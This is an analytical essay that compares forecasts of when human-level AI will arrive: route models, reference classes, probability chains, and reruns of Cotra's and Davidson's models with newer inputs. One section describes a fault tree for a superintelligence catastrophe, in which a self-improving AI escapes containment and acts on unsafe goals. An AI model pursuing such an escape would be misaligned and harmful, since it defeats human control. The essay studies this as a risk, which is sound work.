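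The second number has even less evidence behind it, since none of the six methods has reached HLMI yet. The team considered giving each new method the average chance of the existing ones, perhaps after a delay of about 20 years for it to scale up. With that delay, a method proposed in 2027 could not produce HLMI before about 2047. The catch-all would then hardly affect forecasts for the next two decades, however often new methods appeared. The delay is also a guess, and it would be much too long if AI systems took over most of the research.

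### Mixing in the outside view

The MTAIR team didn't want to rely on routes alone, so it planned to give some weight to two outside-view methods. The first is the reference-class calculation, which the team simplified from a report by Davidson. With ambitious scientific projects as the reference class, the yearly chance of HLMI falls from 1/110 for 2022 to 1/115 for 2027. To get the chance over a longer period, multiply the yearly chances of failure. From 2027 to 2050, most of the terms cancel:

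114/115 × 115/116 × … × 137/138 = 114/138 ≈ 83%

That leaves a 17% chance of HLMI by the end of 2050, assuming it has not arrived before 2027. With the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions as the reference class, the chance is about 7%.

If better hardware is the main cause of better algorithms, the team measures algorithmic progress per doubling of compute instead of per year. The forecast then depends heavily on the chip industry, and a plateau in compute could delay HLMI for a very long time.

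The second outside-view method extends trends in automation until machines do all the work, or trends in the subfields of AI until enough of them reach human level. It isn't clear how many subfields are enough. If all of them must reach human level, the forecast is simply the latest date estimated for any subfield, which is the "later of two" bias again with many more estimates. If only half must, AI might still be unable to do much of what people do by the forecast date.

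The team planned to combine the methods, weighting each by how well that kind of forecast has worked for other technologies. For example, if the model of routes gave a 60% chance by 2050 and the reference class gave 17%, equal weights would give 38.5%. The team also considered lowering the chance of very early dates, reasoning that AI should already be disrupting more of the economy if HLMI were close. Someone who expects a sudden breakthrough would make a smaller adjustment.

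The simulation applies the weights by choosing one method at random for each run. If it chooses an outside-view method, the rest of the MTAIR map receives a date for human-level AI but not the kind of machine that would achieve it. The team asked its readers how to supply the missing information.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, instead combined several routes using a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear power plant might fail. The disaster is at the top of the tree, and each level below it contains the events that could cause the level above. An AND gate means all of those events have to happen, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

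In their tree, catastrophe requires six conditions:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Someone builds a "seed AI" that can improve itself to that level.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

OR gates join the routes under the second condition. A seed AI could be a new design, such as a general AI, a specialist in AI research or a neuromorphic system, or it could be a brain emulation. Emulation has its own AND gate because it requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model and running the model. Catch-all boxes cover any other possibilities.

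The tree has no dates, so it can't show which route comes first. Its "AND/OR?" gate is useful when nobody knows whether one safety measure would be enough or several are necessary. Suppose two measures each have an independent 50% chance of failing. The chance of disaster is 25% if either measure alone would prevent it, and 75% if both have to work. Someone who considers the two cases equally likely should estimate 50%. A similar uncertainty arises in MTAIR, where emulation may or may not require understanding how the whole brain works.

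Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, filled in some illustrative ones, based on the opposing views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel:

| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
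| People fail to give it safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| It doesn't develop safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.905 |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The weights are the authors' judgements of whose argument is stronger on each point. For convenience, they set the probability of each of the other three conditions to 1. One of these is the creation of a seed AI, which they thought had a true probability well below 1. The routes appear only in that part of the tree, so the calculation skips them and its results can't be used to compare them.

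### Ten conditions and a 0.4% chance

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered a long chain of AND conditions in a 2023 essay contest. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, they estimated the chance of AI that can do almost all valuable work, including physical work, at no more than human cost. They listed ten conditions and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had been met:

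| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a long delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
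| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

HLMI doesn't require robots, but dropping that requirement raises the total probability only to about 0.7%. The two authors thought even 3% was unlikely, and that getting above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities.

The usual objection is that long chains like this produce answers that are too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which comes to less than 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures still implied only a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than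 he first appeared, so his chance at the fifth should be higher.

A commenter on the forecast argued that low running costs and a huge expansion of chip production tend to occur together, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were unrelated gives too low a result. The two authors agreed that the steps were strongly connected, but replied that they had already allowed for this. Their 46% chance of the expansion assumed that the earlier steps had happened, and they would otherwise have put it far lower.

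This is a fair defence of the method, because multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct. It is less certain that people can estimate such probabilities well. To judge the fourth condition, a forecaster has to imagine a world that already has AI able to learn faster than people and cheap enough to replace them. Another commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* argued that such AI would automate research, which would speed up the automation of physical work. If so, 60% for robots looks low. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) goes further, claiming that the approach gives systematically low answers even when people multiply conditional probabilities.

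Small errors also add up quickly over ten steps. Ten conditions at 58% each give the same 0.4%, while ten at 80% give 11%.

Some of the conditions may not be necessary. The second commenter expects AI to transform the economy long before it learns as quickly as a person, since developers can train a system on the experience of many copies at once. Without the learning condition, the total rises to 1%. The third condition has the lowest probability, which depends heavily on the two authors' high range for the brain's FLOP/s.

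Another dispute concerns the last five conditions, which together have a 38% chance. A critic argued that if the first five are met before 2043, they will probably be met only shortly before then, leaving little time for a war or pandemic to intervene. The authors replied that they meant disasters that strike earlier and slow the work. The calculation counts these disasters twice unless the first five probabilities assume a world without them.

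Models with many OR gates can overestimate the chance of HLMI, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If each of seven independent routes has a 10% chance of success by some year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 52%. If the true figure for each is 5%, the combined chance is 30%. People are often reluctant to give a named possibility a probability near zero, so a longer list of routes can make HLMI look more likely without any new evidence. MTAIR's list of routes could make its forecast too high for this reason, while its lists of what each route needs could make the forecast too low.

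### Which kind would come first?

The closest thing to a direct expert forecast of which route will win is a survey on a different question. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts in early 2025 about "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience. The experts divided 100% between four possibilities for the first one:

| First digital mind | Median probability | Mean probability |
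|---|---|---|
| A machine learning system | 50% | 47% |
| A brain simulation | 15% | 18% |
| Another type, such as neuromorphic | 10% | 12% |
| None, ever | 20% | 25% |

Excluding "none, ever", machine learning accounts for about 61% of the average probability respondents gave. They mostly based this on investment and current progress. When Caviola and Saad asked which types could have experiences in principle, brain simulations ranked above machine learning, with medians of 88% and 70%. Several respondents expected brain emulation to arrive late, and some thought AI would speed it up.

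The sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Some respondents were also unsure whether the categories were mutually exclusive, since a brain simulation could use machine learning. Machine learning's share should probably be higher for HLMI than in the survey, because doubts about whether such a system could have experiences lowered its share there, and a machine doesn't need experiences to do a job.

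## How well have these models forecast so far?

HLMI doesn't exist yet, so nobody can score these models against its arrival date. But forecasters can check a model's inputs, such as how much a training run would cost by 2025, and rerun the model with better inputs. They have now done both for Cotra's and Davidson's models.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

The earliest brain-based forecasts addressed a simpler question than Cotra's. As Open Philanthropy explains, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil focused on when computers would match the brain's processing power. In 1988 Moravec projected human-level AI for around 2010, but by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Around 1999, Kurzweil expected it in the late 2020s.

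Hardware as fast as the early forecasts required did arrive. Moravec's comparison with the retina implied at most 10^15 calculations per second for a brain, and by 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer was 400 times faster. But a computer that only matches the brain's speed is far too slow for training, since at 10^15 FLOP/s it would need about 16,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. Cotra's main improvement on the early forecasts was to estimate how much computation training would take.

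Karnofsky still finds Moravec's first forecast impressive for 1988, when nobody had a roadmap and most people thought such machines were far off. The AI Futures team also thinks the early forecasts compare well with what others at the time would probably have said. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, Moravec's first date will have been 20 years too early, his second 10 years too late, and Kurzweil's nearly right.

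### Cotra's inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants. Eighty of them were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the participants' answers with Cotra's inputs. The last column of the table below uses Epoch AI's estimates, with yearly growth rates converted into doubling and halving times.

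| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | $400 million (GPT-4.5) |
| Time for that cost to double, from 2025 | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 9 months |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.5 to 2.3 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 8 months |

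Cotra's forecast of spending in 2025 was about 2.5 times too high, while the superforecasters' was more than ten times too low, despite being made two years later. Cotra thought the largest unreleased runs of 2020 cost $2 million to $8 million, so she foresaw most of a very large rise. She also expected growth to slow sharply after 2025, which hasn't happened so far.

Cotra's forecast of how fast compute would get cheaper was only slightly too slow, but her starting level was too low, by an amount that depends on who is buying. She originally estimated that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. In 2022 she raised that figure almost tenfold, because newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price, and utilisation had risen from a third to a half. By 2023 Epoch AI's estimate had passed even the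 new figure. However, anyone who rents an H100 for $2 an hour and achieves 40% utilisation gets about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, less than twice Cotra's original figure.

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* lists the length of training runs as something Cotra and Davidson ignored. The omission probably did little harm to Cotra's forecast, because her spending input was the cost of a whole run, and a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs twice as much.

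Cotra's worst miss was algorithmic progress, the input she had spent the least time on. She relied mainly on one study that retrained six image classifiers, dating from 2012 to 2019, until each matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it involves much more than one narrow, well-defined task. Alexander points to later research that found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet.

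She also assumed that, for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, better algorithms could reduce the requirement at most 100-fold by 2100. A 100-fold reduction takes a little over four years at threefold a year, and about six at Gundlach and colleagues' slower rate of 2.1-fold. Algorithms may therefore already have reached the limit she set for 2100.

By the standards of the time, though, Cotra did well. With the superforecasters' inputs, her model gives a median date of about 2090 and a 20% chance by 2050, compared with 46% using her own. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* gives little weight to the superforecasters' price forecasts because their figures for 2024 and 2030 already looked so wrong.

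### Why two reviews disagree about growth

Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. He drew on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, but Crox puts the expected growth at 2.5-fold a year and the actual growth at about 12-fold.

Alexander and Crox both assume that algorithms improve threefold a year. Their figures for the actual rate differ because Alexander multiplies this by 3.6-fold growth in physical compute, and Crox by roughly fourfold growth.

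The expected rates are harder to explain. From 2025 onwards, Cotra's inputs imply total growth of between 2.1-fold and 2.6-fold a year, which fits Crox's figure. For 2020 to 2025, when she expected spending to rise sharply, they imply roughly four- to sixfold growth a year. Alexander's 3.6 could be an average over both periods, or a mistake, because he also gives 3.6 for actual growth in physical compute.

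The difference matters for the date. Alexander describes the task as crossing about twelve orders of magnitude, from the 10^23 FLOP of GPT-3 in 2020 to about 10^35. At a constant growth rate:

years = 12 / log10(growth per year)

| Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold | 11 | 2031 |

Only the 2.5-fold rate reproduces Cotra's median of about 2050. Changing only the growth rate can thus move the date by almost 20 years. Faster growth also makes the anchors matter less. Raising the compute requirement 1,000-fold delays the date by 7.5 years at the slow rate, but by less than three years at the fast one.

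Alexander blames the error mostly on algorithms, which he says improved by 200% a year instead of 30%. Crox's rates imply that algorithms and physical compute contributed more equally. Correcting only algorithmic progress moves the date from 2050 to about 2036, and correcting only physical compute moves it to about 2037.

### What the reruns found

Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's full model, which also includes AI's contribution to research. This moved the model's predicted date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034.

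Crox then also cut the compute requirement 5,000-fold, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's estimate of the gap between slight and full automation to work out how much more compute full automation would need. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox's central scenario was 2027 or 2028, his conservative one was 2035, and his average was 2030.

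About half of the shift to 2030 came from Crox's guess about automation, although Alexander attributes the date to Epoch AI's numbers. Crox admitted that the guess was hard to support with data, and his aggressive scenario, in which AI could do every task by the end of 2026, now looks wrong.

The 2030 date is a new forecast from Davidson's model with better inputs, not an outcome, and it could be wrong in the same ways as the original. It also depends on fast growth continuing for several more years. In the 12-fold case above, the largest training run of 2031 would take about 4 × 10^29 physical FLOP, twice what Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

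### Do biological comparisons constrain the date?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole approach. He argued that the compute needed for human-level AI depends on the method, and that researchers keep changing the method. An estimate based on evolution, for example, became irrelevant once developers could train neural networks with far less compute. He expected something similar to happen to estimates based on deep learning. If so, the brain's FLOP/s and synapse count are almost useless for predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

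He also suspected that the answer came from psychology. According to a half-joking rule named after the writer Charles Platt, forecasters always put human-level AI about 30 years away. Cotra's median matched the rule at 30 years, but Moravec's two forecasts, at 22 and 41 years, fit it only loosely.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended a more modest use of the method: estimating a rough latest date for transformative AI. He argued that once a project can afford to build it by brute force, someone probably will, unless someone has already found a cheaper way. New methods can therefore only make it arrive sooner. Yudkowsky replied that even this bound fails if brute force doesn't work at any scale.

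Early arrival of HLMI can't count against a model that gives only a latest date. But Cotra also recommended reading her results as a rough central estimate, and they gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now favour.

In his 2026 review, Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before the 2050s, but that the change of method Yudkowsky predicted hasn't happened. Progress has come mostly from larger training runs and better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky also suspected that if GPT-3's design were scaled up and trained in the same way, it would level off at about GPT-4's abilities. Later models have gone well beyond GPT-4, but with the help of reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so they don't test this directly.

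A critic replied to Alexander that long reasoning was the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind, since GPT-5 improved greatly on GPT-4 with less than ten times the training compute. The critic is partly right, because Cotra's model has no input for the compute a system uses while answering. But the systems are still large neural networks, and long reasoning is much closer to an ordinary advance in deep learning than to a replacement for it.

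The critic's stronger point is that combining rough guesses works only if every guess has some connection to the truth. If someone multiplies five such guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. The critic thought that an anchor based mostly on the nervous systems of worms had no connection to the truth, and that including it cast doubt on the other anchors too. Alexander responds that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result. This defends the median estimate, but it also means that the extreme anchors did little except widen the range.

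The critic also said that Cotra had been wrong and Yudkowsky right. That verdict is premature because it compares both of them with current opinion, which could also turn out to predict human-level AI too early, as Moravec's first forecast did. Yudkowsky also gave few dates. *Biological Anchors* mentions that he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

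### How much depended on a few inputs

Cotra put most of her effort into the compute requirement. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, a 2022 critique, points out that her distribution for it covered more than 20 orders of magnitude, while she gave the growth inputs relatively little attention.

nostalgebraist had argued that the whole model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. He added, almost in passing, that its forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks he picked the wrong main target but was right that a complicated model can depend on one or two weak guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety at Apollo Research, objected that Cotra used single values for the growth inputs where she should have used ranges. His own version of the model, from 2022, had a median of 2036.

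Kokotajlo recalls adjusting each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to his own best guess and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that people start with a date and then find inputs to match. Kokotajlo replied that working through the model had changed his mind about the date, though he agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions.

One reader of Alexander's review suspected a milder version of the same problem in Cotra's report. If she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the forecast date plausible. Alexander doubted this, because there was little other research on algorithmic progress at the time. The reader pointed out that Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022 through several other changes, so the model could have given an earlier date. Cotra said those changes came mostly from further thought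 and conversation, not from events.

In *Open Thread 422*, Schneider-Joseph objects that Cotra's comparisons of technology with nature hardly depend on the algorithms of 2020. This objection also affects the date. If her estimate described the algorithms of 2010, ten years of threefold annual progress would have lowered the requirement about 59,000-fold by 2020. At 12-fold annual growth, that brings the date forward by about four and a half years. If her estimate described the algorithms of 2030, the date would move back by the same amount.

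### Which parts of the models have had a test

Events since 2020 have tested the growth inputs for deep learning, and several were much too low. Only the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, has been tested much. In 2020 terms, Grok 4's training used about ten times as much compute as that anchor's median, which counts against more than half of its distribution. Most of the range the other anchors cover is still out of reach. Alexander thinks the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but this is only his impression.

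The MTAIR team published no dates to score. Its other routes have received little funding, so their lack of progress is weak evidence about whether they would work. Whole brain emulation has had a partial test. Sandberg and Bostrom forecast that the hardware for a human-sized spiking network would arrive in 2019, which seems to have been somewhat early, since Fudan University's 2024 simulation still ran far more slowly than a brain.

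### How the AI Futures team graded itself

The AI Futures team has been unusually open about its mistakes. In April 2025, one version of its earlier model predicted AI that could outperform a company's best programmers by January 2027. The model it published that December moved the date to December 2031. The team traced the five-year difference to four causes:

- About two years came from overestimating how much partly automated research would speed up progress. The old model ignored the fact that improvements get harder to find, and it also contained a bug.
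- About one year came from leaving out the computing power that experiments need.
- About one year came from new projections in which computing power and research staff grow more slowly.
- About one year came from revised estimates of other inputs. Just over half of this was because the time horizon at an 80% success rate had grown more slowly than the team predicted.

So a comparison with events accounts for only about seven months of the change.

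With Lifland's inputs, that model gave a median of December 2028, but he moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify. He later thought this adjustment had been right, and he made a similar one to the new model's result. Moving Cotra's forecast later in the same way would have made it worse, because her largest mistakes had already made the date too late.
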